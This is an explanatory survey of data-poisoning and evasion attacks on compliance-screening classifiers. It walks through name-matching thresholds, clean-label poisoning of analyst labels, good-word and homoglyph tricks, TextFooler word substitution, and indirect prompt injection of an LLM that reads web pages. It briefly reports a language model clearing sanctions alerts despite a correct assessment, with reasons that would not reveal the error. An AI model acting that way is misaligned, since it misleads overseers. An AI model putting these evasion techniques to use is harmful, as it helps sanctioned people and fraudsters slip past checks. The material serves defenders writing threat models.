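# Data poisoning and evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers used in compliance screening

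## What screening classifiers do and the two ways to attack them

Compliance screening means checking people, texts or transactions against a law, list or policy and flagging those that may breach it. The law requires banks to screen their customers against sanctions lists, and online platforms screen messages against their own rules. There is too much to check by hand, so software makes the first pass. That software is often a classifier, a program that uses patterns drawn from past examples to sort cases into classes (here "let through" and "flag"). A flagged case is called an alert. A person or another program then clears or escalates the alert, and that decision is called the disposition.

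People with something to hide can attack a screening classifier by disguising what they submit to it (evasion) or by corrupting the data it learns from (poisoning). Both attacks exploit the way screening normally works and the errors it normally makes.

### What organisations screen

Sanctions screening requires a bank to compare every customer with every entry on government lists of people and companies with whom nobody may do business. One person may appear under several aliases, and a name originally written in Arabic or Cyrillic script has no single correct form in Latin letters. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and similar public registers, and reports 293 source datasets from 45 jurisdictions.

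In adverse-news screening, the bank has no such list and instead searches published reports for signs that a customer is involved in corruption, fraud or other financial crime. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says in its *Negative News Screening FAQs* that there is no agreed definition of negative news, and that each institution has to decide which offences matter to it and whether an allegation is enough. A reviewer may discount an alert because the birth date differs, the customer turns out to be the plaintiff, or the source is not credible.

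*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the top ten web results for a name. The model assesses whether each document concerns the right person, how negative it is and how risky the activity is, and the system combines these answers into a score between 0 and 1. Across three models, prolific computer scientists, chosen as people with nothing to find, averaged 0.015 to 0.029, while people on the US sanctions list averaged 0.73 to 0.863. The gap is wide, but these two groups should be easy to tell apart. People on regulators' watchlists, who are probably closer to the cases a bank struggles with, averaged under 0.18. The averages also don't show how many individuals fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

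Transaction monitoring systems screen payments. When a system raises an alarm, a bank officer reviews it and either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023). The paper cites a finding that over 98% of alarms can be false. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) reports that banks still review thousands of alerts every week, mainly to dismiss the false ones.

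Newer detectors waste less of the analysts' time. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use of a detector for money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. Over 89% of the detector's alerts were useful, compared with 61% for the existing rules. The 89% figure covers only the alerts the detector raised, so it doesn't account for mules the detector missed.

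Content rules are the broadest case. An email provider blocks spam, and a platform removes whatever its policy bans. There is usually no name to look up, so the classifier has to work from the text or image itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that works much like a bank's alert queue. Several models analyze different aspects of a page, and pages with uncertain results go to security analysts.

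### One customer, step by step

An invented customer, Kerim Haddad, was born on 12 March 1972. A clerk enters the name as "HADDAD, KERIM". The sanctions list includes a Karim Haddad, also invented, born on 12 March 1971.

The software first normalises both names by converting them to lower case and removing accents and punctuation. It then computes a matching score. One common kind of score ignores word order. It lines up the words that the two names share and compares what remains, so the pair becomes "haddad kerim" and "haddad karim". The software counts the characters that both strings contain in the same order (11, with the space), doubles that number, and divides it by the combined length of 24, which gives 0.92, or 92 out of 100.

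A score of 92 raises an alert only if it reaches the software's threshold. Huyut (2026) set the threshold at 85 in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*. OpenSanctions scores from 0 to 1 with a default threshold of 0.7, and its *Tuning the matching algorithm* suggests 0.8 or even 0.85 for users with little tolerance for false alerts. Thresholds for different scoring methods are not comparable, so 0.7 in one tool may be stricter than 85 in another. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, offers a public search tool that compares names by their characters and by their sound (*How does Sanctions List Search work?*, 2021). Users choose the threshold themselves, and OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one because the facts differ from search to search.

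Kerim Haddad's score of 92 raises an alert, which a level-1 analyst opens. Under the policy in Huyut's study, the analyst may clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else, meaning a birth date that conflicts with every date on the entry or a genuinely different name. Neither a spelling variant nor a birth year that is off by one, with the same day and month, meets that standard. The analyst therefore escalates the alert to a level-2 investigator, who has to establish who the customer is.

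Now suppose that the customer is Abdurrahman Haddad and the list has Abd al-Rahman Haddad. The first is a Turkish spelling of the same name. In this toy example, whether an alert appears depends on how a programmer chose to handle hyphens. If normalisation turns the hyphen into a space, the strings share 16 characters out of a combined length of 38, and the score is 84, so no alert appears and no analyst sees the account. If normalisation deletes the hyphen, the combined length is 37, the score is 86, and the alert appears.

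### What the classifier learns, and how it errs

The score above is a fixed formula. Other tools learn theirs by training, which means adjusting a program until its answers fit a set of past examples. Each example comes with a label, the answer that someone has recorded as correct, and with features, the measurements the program works from. The older OpenSanctions matcher that Smith and colleagues tested has 18 features, among them the overlap between names, their similarity in sound, the agreement of dates and any shared identity numbers. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

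p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₈x₁₈))

Training searches for weights that make *p* high for pairs labeled "match" and low for the rest. Most of the labels came from OpenSanctions' analysts, who compared records side by side. A bank can use past dispositions as labels. A transaction monitor can work the same way, using features of payments instead of features of names.

Such a tool can flag someone innocent (a false positive) or fail to flag a case that should be escalated (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. False positives make up most of the workload because real targets are rare. If one customer in 100,000 is on a list and the software wrongly flags just 1% of the innocent, analysts will face about a thousand false alerts for every true one.

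Smith and colleagues found that the matcher missed only about 0.6% of true matches, and that about 84% of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct. The 84% figure makes the matcher look better than it is, because an earlier filter had already removed the easy non-matches. As a result, 77% of the pairs in the test were true matches, so labelling every pair a match would have been right 77% of the time. No sensible threshold would prevent some of the errors. For example, Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two different men called Khalid Mehmood, with different identity numbers and different fathers, and the matcher scored them at 0.98.

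### How much goes wrong with no attacker

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, measured both kinds of error in a test published in November 2026. Huyut screened 12,200 synthetic customers against a watch list of 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed persons under varied spellings and birth dates. The other 11,000 were not on the list, including namesakes and people with similar surnames.

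Matching lost the most people. The basic matcher found every listed person whose name was exact, an alias or in a different word order, and 99% of those whose names had typing errors. It found 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. A second matcher, which compares a language model's numerical representations of names, raised that to 74%. The basic matcher missed 6.9% of all 1,200 listed people, and those it missed never reached an analyst.

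Three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then did the level-1 work on the alerts from the basic matcher. Huyut compared them with escalating every alert and with a simple rule that clears an alert only when the birth dates conflict.

| Who decides at level 1 | Listed persons not escalated | The same, without 21 faulty test customers | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
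|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0.0% | 0.0% | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0.0% | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The saving in labour is very large. Huyut had also registered a safety test in advance, which a model would pass if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points worse than the date rule's, with allowance for chance. All three models passed. But the date rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting birth date. Huyut traced the misses to a bug in the program that generated the customers. The program was meant to introduce small slips in the date, but for 21 people it produced real conflicts, such as changing the 30th to the 18th. The date rule correctly cleared these people under the policy, but the scoring counted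 each one as a miss. The models escalated most of them, against the policy, and the scoring counted those escalations as correct.

Without those 21 customers, the rule misses nobody, while the models miss 1.6% to 2.2% and none of them passes. Huyut reported both versions. The correction came after the fact, and Huyut did not rerun the models on repaired data, but the original conclusion seems very unlikely to hold.

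The models made different kinds of errors. One treated harmless date slips as conflicts, and another mistook spelling variants for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, qwen3.8-flash-next assessed the name and date correctly but still cleared the alert, so a supervisor who read only the stated reasons would have found nothing wrong.

The miss rates in the table exclude listed persons whom the matching stage had already missed. Across both stages, 100 to 108 of the 1,200 listed persons got through, or 8% to 9%. The weakness is real, but that rate will not carry over to a real bank, because Huyut chose the mix of spellings and made listed persons far more common than they would be among real customers.

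In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions opened a Bank of Scotland account with a UK passport. The name on the passport differed from the one on the sanctions list by a few letters and a middle name, and the changed letters were common variations between Russian and English. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK Treasury's sanctions office, the bank's software raised no sanctions alert. A separate check for politically prominent people did raise one, and a reviewer discovered that the customer had been on the sanctions lists. The reviewer then wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed the name, when only the EU had. The account stayed open for four more days and took in £75,000. OFSI fined the bank £160,000 but did not allege that the customer had chosen the spelling to deceive.

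Nobody in Huyut's test was trying to hide either, so an attacker may only need to find and exploit a gap that already exists in the filter.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier wrongly lets it pass. The classifier itself does not change. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers found 100 samples doctored by attackers among 4,600 that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no advanced mathematics. The true number may well be higher, because the 4,600 samples did not include pages that the detector had passed with confidence.

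In the name-screening pipeline, an attacker attempts evasion by changing what the customer submits, before normalisation, to bring the score below the threshold. Where a language model handles level 1, the attacker can also target the disposition by altering the text the model reads.

Poisoning means corrupting training data or labels so that the classifier learns what the attacker wants. Suppose a corrupt level-1 analyst clears every alert on payments through one trading company. The bank stores those dispositions as labels, and the next version of its classifier learns to treat such payments as harmless. The damage appears when that version scores new payments, which the company no longer needs to disguise. In a poisoning attack known as a backdoor, the attacker corrupts the training data so that a chosen pattern changes the classifier's output, and later puts that pattern into the input.

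Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of spam filters to 2004 and poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008. What an attacker can achieve depends on their goal, their access to the system and their knowledge of it, and on how the system's settings were chosen. A fixed formula such as the one that scored Kerim Haddad has no training data to poison, but its threshold may still be vulnerable. Huyut set the second matcher's threshold by testing a pilot group of ordinary customers and picking the lowest value that kept their extra alerts to an average of 0.10 each. If a bank tuned its threshold this way on live applications, anyone who could get enough innocent lookalikes into the pilot could raise the threshold for everyone.

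## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a system has to withstand. For a screening classifier, it covers what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change, what feedback they get and what resources each attempt takes. A claim that a classifier is secure means little without a threat model, because an attacker who can edit the classifier's code will always succeed, while one who gets a single blind attempt needs luck.

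### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity attack makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, which in screening is usually a miss. An availability attack makes the system useless to everyone else, for example by setting off more false alerts than analysts can handle. A privacy attack extracts confidential information, such as whose records were in the training data.

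How selective the attacker is also matters. Someone who needs one particular customer to pass can't move on to an easier case, whereas a spammer may be content if one message in a thousand arrives. Both want a practical result, such as an open account or a delivered message, and fooling the model is only a means to that. The threat model therefore has to cover the whole system, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In the Bank of Scotland case, the name match failed, but a separate check still raised an alert.

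A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only use the system as an ordinary customer would. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, which features the classifier uses but not its weights. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, and defenders test against it mainly to find the worst case. Still, relying on secrecy is risky. A bank that leaves its matching software at the vendor's published default threshold should assume that attackers know the threshold.

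The guide lists six attacker capabilities. Attackers may control some of the training data, the model, its source code, or the inputs at the time of use, and they may be able to query the model and see its answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which attackers can add training examples but can't choose the labels. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. A backdoor normally requires control of both the training data and later inputs.

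Most of this goes back to a taxonomy developed at the University of California, Berkeley, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) set out in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they alter the training data, whether they harm integrity, availability or privacy, and how specific their targets are. Vassilev and colleagues keep the three harms, divide attacks by stage of learning, and add finer categories for the attacker's knowledge and access.

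The older paper is still useful on how much an attacker can change. Its insertion model lets the attacker add a few records with any content, while its alteration model lets them change every record, but only slightly. The alteration model suited a detector that learned what normal traffic on a computer network looks like. An attacker who saw only the traffic at their own entry point, and added enough to raise average traffic by 10%, increased the share of later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. This result is usable because it comes with details of what the attacker knew and a limit on how much they could change.

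### Feedback and cost

Some systems return only a decision, while others also return a score, which lets an attacker see whether a change helped even when the decision stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a public web service, but hardly anyone can open 1,000 bank accounts to test a classifier.

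Many real systems reveal even less to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which look first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally at the content. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer caught them, and the first layer is meant to stop rapid, repeated queries. Attackers also get delayed feedback from banks. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that an accepted payment may still lead to a blocked card after an investigator reviews it. Each test also uses up a stolen or cloned card, which costs money.

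Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winning team of two used 320 queries and submitted its last entry on day 42. The person in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, since they waited to see how others did, but Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a query count leaves out time and expertise.

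A short threat model for a sanctions filter might read as follows. A listed person wants to open one account, which makes this a targeted integrity attack. They know that the bank allows for spelling differences, but not how much. They can submit any spelling that their identity documents support. They learn only whether the account opens, perhaps days later, and a failed attempt may expose them to investigation. A defender can test the filter against this model and can also see what would make its assumptions false, such as a clerk who tells applicants their matching score.

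### The two attacks in symbols

Let *z* be the raw input that the attacker would submit if there were no filter, such as a name. The software turns *z* into a list of features, written φ(*z*), which are the *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on of the earlier matching formula. Let θ stand for everything the classifier learned in training, meaning the weights and the constant in that formula. The classifier's score is then *p*(φ(*z*); θ), and an alert appears if the score is at least the threshold *t*. Evasion is the following search:

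find *z*′ in *A*(*z*) such that *p*(φ(*z*′); θ) < *t*

Here *z*′ is the altered input, and *A*(*z*) is the set of alterations that the attacker can make and that still serve their purpose.

Most of the difficulty is in defining *A*(*z*). Work on images often uses a size limit, which *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) writes as *g*(δ) ≤ ε, where δ is the change, *g* measures its size and ε is the largest size allowed. The size of a change is a poor guide for names. Changing one letter turns Maria into Mario, a different person, while Abd al-Rahman and Abdurrahman differ in several characters but can refer to the same man. A sanctions team would do better to define *A*(*z*) as the spellings that could appear on a genuine document.

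Poisoning has two levels, because the attacker chooses data and the defender then trains on it:

choose *D*′ in *B* to make the sum of *p*(φ(*z*); θ\*) over all *z* in *T* as small as possible,

where θ\* is the θ that minimises *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *D*′)

*D* is the honest training data, *D*′ is what the attacker adds, and *D* ∪ *D*′ is the two sets combined. *B* is the set of additions the attacker can make, for example at most 50 records with labels that an analyst would assign. *L* measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels, so θ\* is what honest training produces from corrupted data. *T* contains the cases that the attacker later wants to pass. An attacker targeting availability would change the first line to aim for high scores on innocent customers.

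In a toy version, a monitor learns only one number, the score θ that it gives to every payment through one trading company. It learns θ from past alerts, labelled 1 for "escalated" and 0 for "cleared". If *L* is the sum of squared differences between θ and the labels, training sets θ to the average label. If six of ten alerts were escalated, θ is 0.6, which is above the alert threshold of 0.5, so the company's payments raise alerts. Adding *k* cleared alerts changes the score to 6/(10 + *k*). Two extra cleared alerts lower it to exactly 0.5, which still raises an alert, and a third lowers it to about 0.46, which does not.

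A corrupt analyst could supply those three labels. An honest analyst could also supply them, if the company sent three innocent payments that raised alerts and the analyst rightly cleared them. This second method is clean-label poisoning, and a bank would find no wrong disposition in its records. With a real classifier, the attacker can't work out by hand which records to use. They would have to retrain a model for each set of records they consider, or approximate the effect, and the mathematically optimised versions of the attack may require white-box access to the model and its data.

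### Why attackers control inputs more than features or labels

An attacker chooses raw inputs, such as the spelling of a name, the text of a message or the amount of a payment. The defender's software then computes the features, often from information that the attacker can neither see nor alter. Suppose one feature divides a payment by the account's average. A payment of 2,000 from an account that averages 200 gives 10. An attacker who wants the value to be 2 can't edit it directly and has to find real payments, on an account with a real history, that produce it. Lunghi and colleagues write that such payments are, in general, extremely hard or even impossible to find. They also mention features that fraudsters don't normally know, such as the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal.

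A defender learns little from an attack that edits the feature list directly until someone shows that a real input could produce the edited list. A classifier may fail such a test only because the edits describe customers who could not exist. Passing is still reassuring if the edits covered everything an attacker could do.

Attackers usually have less direct access to labels, because analysts or moderators assign them. Huang and colleagues judged it hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to trick them into marking odd-looking legitimate mail as spam. They made an exception for web mail, where the users who label messages may be malicious. The same exception applies to any platform that trains on users' reports.

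### When the screened person writes the sources

In adverse-news screening, the defender's evidence can include the attacker's input. Chernakov and colleagues' system searches for a name and has a language model judge the top ten pages. The customer may have written or paid for some of those pages, so they don't need to alter the application form.

The system averages the page scores for each of its three questions. Suppose four pages describe a fraud and score 0.9 for negativity, while six neutral pages score 0.1. The average is 0.42. If the subject publishes two neutral pages that push two of the critical ones out of the top ten, the average falls to 0.26. The language model receives all the page scores and justifications before it produces a final risk score, so that score may fall by less. A page could also contain text addressed to the model (indirect prompt injection). A rival could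 publish false accusations to get an innocent person flagged.

Chernakov and colleagues warn that the system will miss pages that rank too low, and that search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher, is largely outside their control. They treat this as a coverage problem and don't test the system against a hostile subject. Their search module can exclude social media profiles and directory sites, which would remove some of the pages that subjects can most easily write about themselves, though they give relevance as the reason.

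The bank does not train any models here and needs no labels, so it has no training set of its own for an attacker to poison. But it depends on models that other companies trained.

### Four systems compared

The table lists the exposures of an invented company that runs a bank and a messaging platform. The last column ranks the exposures by how many outsiders can reach them and how much those outsiders could gain.

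| System | Inputs | Labels | Retrieved sources | Pretrained model | Watchlist | Exposures, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name screening | Customer; clerk who types the name | Analysts, if the matcher learns from dispositions | None | Supplier, if a language model reviews alerts | Governments; data vendor; staff who load it | Inputs, labels, watchlist, model |
| Adverse media | Customer, who gives the name | None in Chernakov's design | Anyone who publishes, including the customer; search engine | Supplier | None | Sources, inputs, model |
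| Transaction monitoring | Payer, payee and their helpers | Analysts; customers who report fraud | None | Supplier, if any | Staff who list suspect accounts | Inputs, labels, watchlist, model |
| Content rules | Anyone with an account | Moderators; users who report messages | Linked pages, if the system opens them | Supplier | Staff who list banned links and images | Inputs, labels, sources, model, watchlist |

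The order is a judgement, and a different assumption can change it. If the threat model includes a dishonest employee, the watchlist moves to the top for name screening. Few people can edit it, but deleting a person's entry stops every alert on them, however the name is spelled. If the matcher is a fixed formula, labels drop out of the ranking. The pretrained model ranks low because an attacker would have to compromise a supplier, but a bank that downloads models from little-known publishers should rank it higher.

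### What real attackers do

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access. The conditions for black-box evasion held for 34.6% of respondents, and those for white-box evasion for 4.1%. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, a range that was uncommon in the survey. However, 48.1% of respondents adapted models trained by others, which could already be poisoned. The survey measured access rather than attacks, and only 4.8% of the respondents' companies were in finance or insurance, so the figures are weak evidence about banks.

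There is less evidence of actual attacks, and most of the known ones are low-tech. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The known poisoning cases involve systems that kept learning from data the public sent them. For example, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the VirusTotal service until it misclassified that family. Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning is very hard in payment fraud because the attacker's transactions are a tiny share of the daily volume, but they add that retraining may make poisoning easier by giving recent data extra weight.

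Much of the research on evasion uses gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients. In August 2022 they searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their phishing study, described earlier, they stopped after finding 100 doctored pages. About half of one month's 9,174 uncertain pages were still unchecked and probably included more. The most common trick, found on 25 of the 100 pages, was to alter the styling of the company's name.

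Inexpensive attacks can work well enough. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that realistic, inexpensive changes made phishing detectors 3% to 10% worse, although some detectors withstood the most realistic changes. Many sophisticated "real-world" attacks are demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises this objection to cases that academics staged without malice, sometimes against live products.

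The claim that attackers don't use gradients seems to fit the attacks people have caught, but the evidence has gaps. The phishing study, for example, would have missed any gradient attack good enough to make the detector confident. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real use, but it cites their paper for this and adds no independent observation.

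An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps whichever scores best and repeats. This requires feedback from the model but not access to its weights. An attacker can also train a surrogate model and attack the copy, which researchers have tried against bank fraud detectors. A bank that uses off-the-shelf matching software should therefore ask whether a stranger could get the same software and test names at home.

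The case for leaving automated search out of the threat model also rests on its cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks. AI systems that write software have since made such engineering much cheaper. It still makes sense to test the simple tricks first, because attackers are known to use them, but a defender in 2026 shouldn't exclude automated search based on what attackers did in 2022.

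## How text is altered to get past a classifier

A text classifier splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, before it computes a score. An attacker can disrupt this splitting by changing characters. Adding harmless words exploits the way the score combines evidence, and substituting words exploits what the classifier has learned about particular words. Rewriting a whole passage exploits the classifier's dependence on the wording of its training examples.

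### Added harmless words

A hypothetical classifier for adverse news gives the word "bribery" a weight of +2.0 and "indicted" a weight of +1.5. Most other words have a weight of zero, and the constant, also called the bias, is −1.0. An article about a contractor indicted for bribery scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. The formula used earlier for name matching converts this score into a probability of 0.92. The classifier flags the article because the probability is above 0.5.

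Now someone who controls the page adds five words that the classifier associates with harmless news, such as "orchestra" and "harvest", each with a weight of −0.6. This lowers the score by 3.0 to −0.5, and the probability to 0.38. Four words would have left the probability at 0.52, just enough for a flag. The page still contains the full accusation, but the classifier only adds up weights, so enough harmless words can offset its weight.

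*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats evasion as a search for the shortest path through a graph. Each point in the graph is a version of the input, and each link is a permitted change with an assigned length. The length of the shortest path to a version that passes measures how hard the classifier is to evade. If each added word has length 1 and no word has a weight below −0.6, the shortest such path for the toy article, using only added words, has length 5.

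Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages more than twenty years ago. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this on a short advertisement for a spyware remover. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions with randomly chosen words and ran them through two filters. With 100 common English words, the SpamBayes filter passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. With 100 words from a dictionary, many of them rare, it passed none, though it was unsure about 978. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version. A test on one message can't show how often the trick works, but the results varied greatly with the choice of words and filter.

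*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured the trick on a much larger scale, with filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other used logistic regression, which sets all the weights together and has the same kind of formula as the toy classifier. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

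| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text, no tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. The naive Bayes figure comes from a collection of news articles, and the logistic regression figure from a collection of online discussions. Each collection was the worst choice for the other filter, and an attacker with no feedback wouldn't know which to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them.

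In the tests in the other rows, the attacker only needed to see whether the filter blocked a message. The attacker starts with one message that passes and one that is blocked, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that is only just blocked. The attacker then adds single dictionary words to this message, and any word that gets it through is a good word. Accuracy on ordinary messages was a poor guide to security. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it relied on a few heavily weighted words, and an attacker who could test messages against it needed to add fewer words to get past it.

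Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be a reasonable number for a spammer who wanted to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, gives efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it. These methods suit an attacker with a single message, but they also need queries.

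The added words don't have to be visible to the recipient. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several attachment parts of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer put a list of reputable web domains in the first part, which the filter would process but the recipient would not see. Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, does not say how much spam got through. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) reports that spammers also began in 2005 to put the whole message inside an image, which people could read but text filters could not. An adverse-news system has a similar weakness if it processes web page text that is hidden from analysts.

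### Changed characters

An attacker can also disguise an incriminating word instead of outweighing it. Lowd and Meek mention "vi@gra", which any recipient understands but an older filter had no weight for. If someone misspells "bribery" in the toy article, the classifier no longer adds that word's +2.0. The score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the article is still flagged. Misspelling "indicted" as well leaves only the constant of −1.0, and the probability falls to 0.27.

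Unlike a misspelling, a look-alike character, or homoglyph, changes a word without readers seeing the difference. Computers store each character as a number in a standard called Unicode. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same have different numbers, so swapping one for the other produces a different string that looks identical on screen.

Modern classifiers rely on a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces called tokens. It has a fixed vocabulary, built from ordinary text, in which a common word is usually a single token. A word with a foreign letter in it matches no entry, so the tokenizer breaks it into smaller pieces. With a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a", "fraud" might become "fr", one or two tokens for the Cyrillic letter, and "ud". The training data contains "fraud" thousands of times and that sequence of pieces hardly ever, so what the classifier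 learned about the word no longer applies. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a finding that changing 10% of the characters alters the tokenization 70% of the time.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, October 2026) measured how replacing characters in a text affects a detector of AI-written text. The detector was built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that developers often adapt into classifiers. It caught every sample before the attack. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples through, and replacing 10% let 32% through. From 20% upwards, the share levelled off at about 41%. These figures are rough, because the paper also reports a 30% success rate for the attack at the same threshold, for an unspecified number of replacements.

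Creanga and Dinu attribute the effect of look-alike characters to tokens that are rare or unknown to the model. Rare tokens are probably the right explanation, because RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character as a series of bytes and doesn't need an "unknown" token. Software can reverse most of the damage by converting look-alikes back to Latin letters before tokenization.

A screening classifier may be built like this detector, with a pretrained model that processes tokens, further training on labelled examples and a threshold. Look-alike characters disrupt tokenization, so a screening classifier that doesn't clean its input probably has the same weakness. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because the detector judges how a text is written, and the evidence for that is spread over the whole text. Creanga and Dinu also had a program try to beat the detector by swapping words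 one at a time, and in 49 of 50 texts it found no swap worth making. Whether an article counts as adverse news may depend on a name and two or three words about an offence, so a few altered characters in the right place could do more harm than 15 scattered ones.

The detector was also badly calibrated. At its normal threshold, it labelled 76.3% of formal human writing as machine-made, an error rate too high for any screening team to use. The test covered only one detector and only English text.

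### Substituted words

Changes made without feedback from the classifier often fail to get text past it. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small language model to recognise spam text messages, then altered a few spam messages in a fixed order, replacing some letters with digits, inserting spaces and adding a polite phrase at the end. The model still classified them all as spam. This was a small teaching exercise, but it illustrates why most research on word substitution uses a search, in which the classifier's outputs guide each change.

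The best-known method is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It requires the classifier's score but no knowledge of how the classifier works. TextFooler first ranks the words by importance, deleting each one in turn and recording how much the score changes. In the toy article, deleting "bribery" lowers the score by 2.0 and deleting "indicted" lowers it by 1.5, so "bribery" ranks first.

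Next the program looks for replacements among up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It discards those that are a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a second program that compares whole sentences. If any of the remaining replacements change the decision, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning from among them. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

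Suppose "kickbacks" and "accused" appeared less often in the adverse news used to train the toy classifier, and have weights of only +0.4 and +0.2. Replacing "bribery" with "kickbacks" lowers the score to 0.9. Replacing "indicted" with "accused" then lowers it to −0.4, a probability of 0.40. The article passes, though it still describes corruption, because the classifier learned only weights for particular words.

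In the original results, the attack cut the accuracy of a fake-news classifier built on BERT, the model from which RoBERTa was developed, from 97.8% to 19.3% by changing 11.7% of the words. The articles averaged 885 words, and each took about 4,400 queries to the classifier. For film reviews of about 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 166 queries per review.

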